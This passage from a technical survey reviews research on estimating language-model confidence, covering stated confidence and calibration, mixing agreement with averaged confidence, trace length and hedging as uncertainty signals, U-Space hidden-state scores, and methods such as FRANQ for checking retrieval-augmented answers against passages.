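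Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which part of the reasoning helps, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and changes of direction and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Even this one-sided trace ranked answers better than no trace, which gave an AUROC of 0.689. Considering other answers therefore seems to lower the stated confidence when there are reasons for doubt, while a trace with only supporting steps makes the model overconfident.

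Removing hedges such as "maybe" worsened ECE to 0.109 but raised AUROC to 0.837. The model's stated confidence was then almost always 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a less favorable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 for a confidence between 0 and 100 on five benchmarks. The models often stated more than 85%, even when wrong. Calibration went from good to poor as accuracy fell, as one would expect from models that state similar confidence whatever the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this pattern least.

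Mei and colleagues then varied how much Claude and o3-mini could reason. More reasoning improved calibration on average, mostly where it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and ECE got worse. The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. That average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the lowest and highest levels.

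The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yoon and colleagues compare extended reasoning with little or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less in models that already reason. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of the trace, calibration didn't reliably improve either. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether more reasoning made the ranking of answers by confidence worse.

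Models sometimes give better-calibrated confidence ratings when asked to review the reasoning behind an answer. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws and rate its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers rated between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A neutral request to reconsider, with no instruction to look for flaws, slightly worsened average calibration.

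### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran questions whether a model's stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. In the experiment, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without being told that another decision will follow. It then receives its answer again, with any reasoning trace, and chooses whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compares how well the stated confidence predicts that choice with how well it predicts whether the answer is correct.

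Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

That difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 0.7, its confidence predicts that choice perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran used four models without extended reasoning, for which answer-token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). So in these models, stated confidence contains something that affects whether the model stands by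 an answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The same test is weaker for reasoning models. Answer-token probabilities were available for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those they ranked answers worse than stated confidence did. Controlling for these probabilities therefore leaves much of the information about correctness in the stated confidence. The shared trace is another possible explanation, because a persuasive but mistaken argument could raise the stated confidence and also make the model more likely to give the answer.

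Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, run without reasoning, just after it answered. The classifier predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer, which is evidence of a causal link.

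Stated confidence gives some information about whether an answer is correct, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77 across all of Kumaran's tests. But asking the same model whether to withhold its answer adds little as a second check, because that choice is closely related to the confidence it states.

### Averaging over runs and mixing with agreement

The confidence a model states depends partly on the reasoning trace that precedes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that, in its tests, stated confidence varied more across different traces for the same question than across repeated ratings of one trace and answer. Averaging stated confidence over several runs should therefore remove some of the noise.

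Del and colleagues tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They averaged only over the runs that gave the most common answer, and also combined this average with agreement in equal parts. If m of the K runs gave the most common answer, then

Averaged confidence = Σ cᵢ / m, with the sum running over those m runs

Mixed score = ½ × agreement + ½ × averaged confidence

where cᵢ is the confidence stated in run i. Suppose three of four runs answer 12, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth answers 14 with 0.95. The averaged confidence is 0.80, agreement is 0.75 and the mixed score is 0.775. The fourth run lowers agreement, but its high confidence has no effect on the average.

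The table gives the average AUROC over the three models and the tasks in each field. STEM here excludes mathematics.

| Score | Runs | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
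| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mixed score | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mixed score | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In every field, the mixed score from two runs did better than either signal alone from eight runs. The way the score is calculated helps explain this. With two runs, agreement is either 1 or 0.5, so a disagreement lowers the mixed score by 0.25, and stated confidence would have to be more than 0.5 higher to make up for it. The mixed score therefore ranks nearly all the questions on which the runs agree above those on which they disagree, and uses stated confidence to rank the questions within each group.

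Del and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals contributed. They also found that mixing helped most in mathematics, where the two signals ranked the questions most differently. With more runs, the rankings became more alike and mixing helped less.

The mathematics result should be treated with some caution because a third of the average comes from AIME, which had only 60 problems. On AIME, the AUROC rose from 0.664 for one stated confidence to 0.895 for the mixed score from two runs. It rose much less on GSM8K (0.687 to 0.777) and on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro (0.787 to 0.855). Without AIME, the average gain falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in STEM and the humanities, and the mixed score from two runs does about as well as stated confidence averaged over eight runs (0.816 and 0.812).

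Stated confidence was also weak on some subjects. On law questions, its AUROC was only 0.574 from a single run. Averaging stated confidence over eight runs raised the AUROC to 0.594, while agreement across eight runs reached 0.668.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, by contrast, found no reliable benefit from mixing. Stated confidence alone reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, which left little room for improvement. With only 100 questions and eight or nine errors per model, the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

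If every run gives the same wrong answer, agreement is 1, so only the stated confidence can lower the mixed score. The overall AUROCs don't show how often it does.

### The wording of the request

Del and colleagues also compared six prompts, three that the model followed while answering and three for a second pass over the finished trace. The table gives the AUROC of each on a smaller selection of tasks.

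| Prompt | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| State an answer and a confidence | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning, then state a confidence | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Reflect on certainty while reasoning | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second pass: rate the trace | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second pass: check the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second pass: look for hedging and certainty | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

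The differences are modest except for the last prompt, and no wording was best in every field. The plain request did well in mathematics and STEM without a second pass. Del and colleagues' main results used the request to reflect on certainty, the weakest of the three single-pass prompts in mathematics. They note that a simpler prompt substantially improved stated confidence on AIME, so part of the mixed score's advantage there may come from using the weaker prompt.

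Equivalent prompts can produce similar average confidence but different scores for individual answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared equivalent prompts on the same fixed answers and found that the stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of decisions to accept or withhold an answer. A threshold set with one prompt may therefore let through more errors with an equivalent prompt.

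### What training to predict accuracy teaches

A model can also learn to give a confidence score from its own record of right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. After training on TriviaQA, their largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K's word problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA together raised the GSM8K result to 0.752.

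In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict the probability that they would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, produced the prediction. On topics left out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.73. Before this training, the models' stated numbers had a correlation of 0.04, though the switch from a written number to a probe may account for part of the improvement.

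Yax and colleagues then compared each prediction with how concentrated the model's answers were, whether or not they were right. For a question with M options, they define

Concentration = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, the concentration is 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is only 0.01. A confidence score that tracks accuracy should then be close to zero, while one that tracks concentration will be high.

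On unfamiliar topics, the trained scores mostly followed concentration. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical subjects and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions correlated 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their scores also followed concentration.

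The same pattern appeared within datasets. Predictions tended to be closer to concentration when the test question was less like the nearest training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from examples how well it performs on a familiar kind of question, but that this knowledge doesn't carry over to other kinds. Concentration is available for any question, and the models learned to use it earlier in training.

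On unfamiliar questions, then, this training mostly teaches a model to estimate in one pass how much its answers would agree if it were sampled repeatedly. This saves computation but doesn't expose an error that the model would make every time. However, Yax and colleagues tested only small models answering without a reasoning trace. A trace might turn up evidence against an answer that the model would otherwise give confidently.

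## Length, hedging and signs of doubt in the reasoning trace

The simplest confidence score that a reasoning trace can supply is its length. Shorter traces count as more confident, so an answer that follows 2,000 tokens of reasoning ranks above one that follows 9,000. The model has already written the trace, so it doesn't have to generate anything more, and the score needs neither token probabilities nor a prompt asking the model how confident it is.

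### Why wrong answers follow longer traces

Hard problems take more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. A model also tends to write more when its first approach fails, because it then tries another or rechecks its work. For both reasons, long traces should end in wrong answers more often than short ones.

Differences in difficulty between problems explain only part of this. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. The traces behind correct answers grew longer as the problems got harder, but within each difficulty level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports a stricter comparison, using two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Each model answered 150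 mathematics problems ten times, and the analysis kept only problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion one. A few extremely long responses could account for much of those averages, but problem difficulty can't, because the analysis compared right and wrong responses to the same problem.

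Length can still be a poor guide to difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* describes models trained from scratch on the steps of A*, a search algorithm. The number of operations A* needs to solve a maze gives an exact measure of the maze's difficulty. The models often wrote very long traces for trivial mazes, and on mazes unlike those in training, trace length was only loosely related to the number of operations needed. These models learned to imitate a search algorithm rather than write English, so the result may not carry over to language models.

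### How much reasoning training adds

Devic and colleagues compared six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes. They used ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice tests and short factual questions. Averaged over the datasets and three prompts, length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75 for the reasoning models, and of 0.57 and 0.60 for the ordinary ones. Devic and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning training. Althoubi quotes slightly different ranges, 0.62 to 0.79 and 0.56 to 0.60, from a 2026 version of the paper. The table gives the averages for the 32-billion-parameter models.

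| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |

Devic and colleagues combined the two signals by measuring each in standard deviations from its average over the dataset, then subtracting trace length from stated confidence. An answer whose stated confidence is one standard deviation above average and whose trace is two standard deviations longer than average scores 1 − 2 = −1. The method needs a batch of answers to compute the averages, but no labels. For the 32B reasoning models, the combined score beat each signal alone in 110 of 120 cases. Length worked about as well when the prompt asked only for an answer as when it also asked for a numeric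 confidence. For OpenThinker2, length averaged 0.735 without that request and 0.738 with it.

The effect can occur without the length normalization in standard GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. This normalization divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length, so a long wrong response gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. That could teach a model to write at length when it is wrong. But when Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, length's average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the normalization and to 0.591 without it.

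However, both gains are small compared with those in the table. Three of the table's four reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and iw-SFT needed only about 1,000 traces. Imitating a model that already writes more when it is wrong may therefore matter more than reinforcement learning.

### Mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi found that length can work just as well as a confidence measure without reasoning training. On MATH-500, length's AUROC averaged 0.872 for the four models that reasoned and 0.878 for the four that did not. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal with reasoning on.

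The type of question made a much larger difference. Across all eight models, length's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics questions and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi argues that this reconciles the two studies, because most of Devic and colleagues' datasets are knowledge tests on which response length varies little.

On open-ended mathematics, even a model with no reasoning training writes out its working, and harder problems need more of it. Gemma-3-27B, for example, averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,911 on the harder AIME. Trivia questions may need little working. Devic and colleagues report that on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 755 characters for right answers and 886 for wrong ones, too small a gap for length to rank answers well. Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model, averaged 2,666 characters for right answers and 4,601 for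 wrong ones.

So reasoning training seems to help most where an ordinary model writes about the same amount for every question, and it isn't needed where the task makes lengths vary. Answer format only roughly indicates which case applies, and it can't explain the gains that Devic and colleagues found within a single test. On MMLU, which is all multiple choice, length's AUROC with one prompt was 0.594 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.825 for OpenThinker2.

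Length also did worse on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. When Althoubi pooled the other four, length's AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Agreement's AUROC fell for seven of the eight, by at most 0.167. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the format effect explains part of length's drop.

A fixed length cutoff would probably carry over to another benchmark even less well than the ranking. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. A 10,000-token cutoff chosen on MATH-500 would probably reject many correct answers on AIME, where the model was right 72% of the time.

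### Hedging as length in disguise

Words such as "maybe" and "wait" look like more direct evidence of doubt than trace length. Devic and colleagues counted six words in each trace: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". For the four 32B reasoning models, this count and trace length had average AUROCs within 0.02 of each other on both prompts they report.

They connect such words with what they call forking tokens, which tend to appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy and the text could easily have continued differently. In two reasoning models, the number of these tokens in a trace had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with the trace's length. That makes the counts hard to interpret, because a trace twice as long will contain about twice as many of any common word.

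Althoubi tested whether hedges add information beyond the length of the trace. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. Althoubi then ranked the traces by hedge count and by length, predicted each trace's hedge rank from its length rank, and used the difference between the actual and predicted ranks as the score. This way, a trace counted as doubtful only if it had more hedges than expected for its length. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Dividing the hedge count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611.

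This correction can overshoot, though. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, so the corrected score usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. This is probably because many of the model's traces had few or no hedges. If two traces have none, the longer one falls further short of its expected count and gets the higher confidence, even though longer traces are more often wrong. The fall to 0.474 is therefore good evidence that most of Qwen3-8B's hedging signal came from length, but it doesn't prove that hedges carry no information beyond length.

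*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers some evidence that reasoning traces contain more hedging when the answer is wrong. Its analysis controlled for trace length, the model and the individual task. On the visual puzzles of H-ARC, wrong attempts had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of tasks, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. The density of self-corrections did not clearly differ between right and wrong attempts on either set.

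*SELFDOUBT* uses the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking in a trace, on the idea that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check its work. Both tend to increase in longer traces, so their ratio should depend less on length than a plain count of hedges does. The method needs only the text, so it can be used with commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities.

### U-Space and the kinds of doubt

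A model can also be unsure without writing any words of doubt. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token, to try to distinguish four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

Braun and colleagues began with two published word lists, one of 61 words that express uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" and "contradictory", and one of 348 that express certainty, such as "doubtless". They used a text-embedding model to sort both lists into the four categories. For each word, they then looked at the hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and found the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. To find it, they measured how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over ordinary text.

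In each category, they averaged the directions for the uncertainty words and subtracted the average for the certainty words, which removes what the two sets have in common. They then made the four resulting directions orthogonal to one another. The procedure doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

To score a trace, the software takes the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning and measures how far it points along each of the four directions. It rescales these four numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Calling them a₁ to a₄,

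Doubt = √(Σ [log(1 + exp(2a_c))]²)

Uncertainty score = doubt × mean token entropy of the trace

with the sum running over the four directions. If all four numbers are 0.5, doubt is 2.63. If all four are −0.5, it is 0.63, so a trace with the same entropy gets about a quarter of the uncertainty score. Every term in the sum is positive, so a strong sign of certainty in one category can't cancel doubt in another. The rescaling does lose some information, because a state that points only faintly towards the four directions gets the same value as one that points strongly in the same proportions.

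Some evidence suggests that models represent these kinds of doubt differently, though the method's breakdown of doubt into kinds has less support than its overall score. Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each category, such as a problem about two vans in which "it" could mean either van, and the same problem with the van named. In Qwen3.5-27B, the average difference in hidden states between paired prompts pointed towards "ambiguous" for the ambiguity pairs and "controversial" for the conflicting-evidence pairs. But the differences for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding one of the four U-Space directions to a model's hidden states could make the model hesitate over simple questions, which is evidence that these directions influence what it writes.

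### Results with length controlled

Braun and colleagues tested the score on three open reasoning models, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. To control for length, they sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten bins by token count, computed AUROC within each bin and averaged the results. The table gives these values, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Magistral Small |
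|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Count of listed uncertainty words | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Doubt alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Doubt × entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

In Braun and colleagues' main comparison, the combined score beat every other method on every model, including some methods that needed several extra passes and one that needed labelled answers. It beat mean token entropy by about 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.06 for Magistral. It also did much better than counting the uncertainty words, so the hidden states contain information that the words in the trace don't.

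Probes trained on labelled answers can do better still, but only on new questions from the benchmark that supplied the labels. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. On such questions, the probe's length-controlled AUROC averaged 0.771 for Gemma, 0.756 for Qwen and 0.720 for Magistral. On other benchmarks, it fell to 0.591, 0.616 and 0.635 respectively, below the combined score, which uses no labels.

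Controlling for length tests whether a score adds information beyond length, not how useful the score is in practice. An operator deciding which answers to withhold has no reason to ignore length. Without the control, length alone had an AUROC of 0.678 for Magistral, higher than the combined score's 0.657. The combined score did better than length for Gemma (0.732 against 0.701) and Qwen (0.743 against 0.677).

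Braun and colleagues also tested the effect of lengthening a trace with irrelevant text. They gave 24 easy factual questions to Gemma 4 and filled the reasoning section with counting ("1, 2, 3...") for up to 20,000 tokens, while the answer stayed the same. Scores that add up token uncertainties rose with every number, and those that average them fell towards the low uncertainty of counting. The doubt value changed modestly and then levelled off. The complete score is more vulnerable to padding than the doubt value, because it multiplies doubt by average entropy, which padding would lower.

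### When less of the reasoning is visible

If models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, the trace will provide less information for confidence scores. Length could even become misleading, because a hard problem that a model works through internally might leave as short a trace as an easy one. A wrong answer to that problem would then get high confidence. Hedging counts would be zero for many answers. Average entropy and the token-by-token curves that Grünefeld and colleagues use to predict correctness would be based on fewer tokens.

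U-Space depends less on what the model writes. About 77% of Gemma 4's traces contained none of the listed uncertainty words, and on those U-Space's length-controlled AUROC was 0.686, nearly the same as on all traces. But the entropy half of the score needs reasoning tokens. The doubt half needs only the marker that ends the reasoning, so it could still be computed for an empty trace. Braun and colleagues measured its ranking quality only with the models' thinking modes on, so it may not rank answers as well without a trace. U-Space also requires access to hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide.

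A provider that hides the trace causes a different problem, because the model still reasons in text. If the service reports the number of reasoning tokens, users can still rank answers by trace length, but they can't count hedges. Agreement and semantic entropy need only the final answers, so they work in either case. Stated confidence does too, but Yoon and colleagues found that it ranked answers less well when the model had no trace to draw on.

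## Checking claims against retrieved documents

The measures covered so far draw only on the model's answers, reasoning or internal states. Retrieved documents add outside evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. Software can then compare the answer with those passages, which may expose an error that the model would repeat in every run.

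### Four questions about one answer

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example of a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. Checking an answer against such passages can involve four questions: whether the passages contain enough information to answer, whether they support the answer given, whether the model took its answer from them, and whether the answer is true.

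| Passages | Where the model got its answer | Sufficient? | Supported? | Used? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name, birth year 1969 | Read 1969 in the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director's name, birth year 1969 | Recalled 1969 from training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director's name only | Recalled 1969 from training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Director's name, wrong birth year 1959 | Read 1959 in the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

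Selective answering depends on the last column.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a support check usually starts by splitting the answer into claims. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, so that "He was born in 1969" becomes "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969". A classifier then estimates whether the retrieved passages entail each claim. The simplest overall score is the share of claims that the passages support, so an answer with four of five claims supported scores 0.8. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes this as the faithfulness score of the evaluation tool RAGAS.

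Results from separate passages are hard to combine. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *SURE-RAG* that relying on the highest support score can lead a system to accept an answer when one passage looks supportive but another necessary fact is missing. Averaging can hide a strong refutation. If one passage refutes a claim with a probability of 0.9 and four others are irrelevant, the average refutation probability is only 0.18. Their method uses several measures, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement between passages, to label the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

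On questions that require combining facts, this method had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.908, averaged over the three labels. Averaging the same classifier's outputs gave 0.652, and asking GPT-4o gave 0.728. A classifier that read all the passages together reached 0.889, so most of the gain seems to come from considering the passages jointly. But Qiu and colleagues built these test cases by removing or altering evidence. On HaluBench, a separate hallucination benchmark, their method scored 0.334 at detecting unsafe answers, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o.

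Checking whether a passage supports a claim can be difficult even for strong models. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort missed 40% of the cases where a claim did not match the passage it cited from a court opinion. Partial support is also common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A yes-or-no check would have to count partial support as either full support or none.

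### How FRANQ combines support with uncertainty

FRANQ estimates whether a claim is true and treats support as only part of the evidence. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a claim faithful if the retrieved text entails it. Their score is

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true if unfaithful)

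Suppose a claim has a 0.8 probability of being faithful to the retrieved documents. If it is faithful, its chance of being true is 0.95. If not, the chance is 0.3, because the claim could still be correct knowledge from training. FRANQ then gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. With a faithfulness probability of 0.2, the result would be 0.43.

A text classifier called AlignScore supplies the faithfulness probability. The other two terms depend on the length of the answer:

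| Answer | Score if the claim is faithful | Score if the claim is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with many claims | Product of the claim's token probabilities, with the passages in the input | The same product, recomputed without the passages |
| Short, treated as one claim | Semantic entropy | EigV, the estimate of the number of meanings among sampled answers |

Both scores for long answers use token probabilities, as does the original version of semantic entropy from Kuhn and colleagues. AlignScore and EigV need only text. FRANQ converts the raw scores into probabilities that a claim is true, using isotonic regression on labelled examples. Its main version fits separate curves to faithful and unfaithful claims.

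For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. For long answers, they wrote or collected 76 questions and had each model answer them with three Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims, and people reviewed those it had marked false or unverifiable. The baselines included token probabilities, self-reported confidence, measures of variation between samples, and AlignScore alone. The table gives PRR over the first half of the rejection curve.

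| Model and answer length | Answer or claim probability | AlignScore alone | Best single baseline | FRANQ, main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, long | −0.029 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Falcon 3B, long | 0.258 | 0.233 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Llama 8B, long | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 4B, long | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.216 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3B, short | 0.454 | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
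| Falcon 3B, short | 0.256 | 0.372 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Llama 8B, short | 0.407 | 0.224 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 12B, short | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

FRANQ beat the best single baseline in seven of eight cases, but by no more than 0.022 on short answers. Comparing repeated answers already achieved most of FRANQ's ranking quality there. On long answers, the advantage was larger for two of the models, but those results come from few questions and depend on how FRANQ converts the scores. A version that fitted its curves to all claims together had PRRs from −0.047 to 0.401 on long answers.

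AlignScore alone did much worse than the best baseline on short answers, which is a reason not to treat support from a document as a measure of truth. It did even worse after GPT-4o inserted plausible errors into half of the passages. For Llama 3B, AlignScore's PRR was then −0.028, while FRANQ's was 0.478. For that test, however, Fadeeva and colleagues changed FRANQ to score faithful claims by their probability without the passages. An operator would know to make this change only if they suspected the sources.

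### Whether the model used the passage

A claim that the retrieved passages support may still have come from the model's memory. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

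Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of those claims, about as often as they did for other claims. The share of claims from memory depends on how implausible the false value is. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving dates by 2 to 5 years gave a share of 4.6%, and moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%.

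Abbas and colleagues then looked for signals that could identify which claims the model had made from memory, without asking it the question again. AUROC here measures how well a signal separates claims by origin, not by correctness.

| Signal | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Whether the passages entail the claim | 0.514 |
| Change in the sentence's likelihood when the passages are removed | 0.669 |
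| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed value when the passages are removed | 0.788 |

Comparing a value's probability with and without the retrieved passages works because the passages change it little when the model already knows the value. If "1969" has a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.90 without them, the model probably knew the year. If the probability without them is 0.01, the passages probably supplied it. Measuring the change only at the value keeps the rest of the sentence from diluting it. Probabilities computed only with the passages present were close to chance for five of the six models.

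Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure of support checks to models citing passages that agree with what they have already written. That can happen with ordinary passages, but it doesn't fully explain the 0.514, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the other cited claims. A reliable support check should have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the classifiers evidently missed many changed values. With unedited passages, even a perfect support check couldn't tell whether the model had read a supported fact or remembered it.

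Comparing probabilities with and without passages measures what the model knew, but a model can know a fact and still follow the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.651. Even at the best threshold for any model, only 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, too few for the flags to be useful if a false alarm is as bad as a miss.

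### Whether the passages are sufficient

Before the model answers, a system can check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer from the information in it. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the information to be true, so it can apply when nobody knows the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

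A search engine's similarity score is a poor measure of whether retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question, since a passage can be closely related to the question without answering it. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer, RINSE, that checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages together sufficient. RINSE ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones for the same example 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly.

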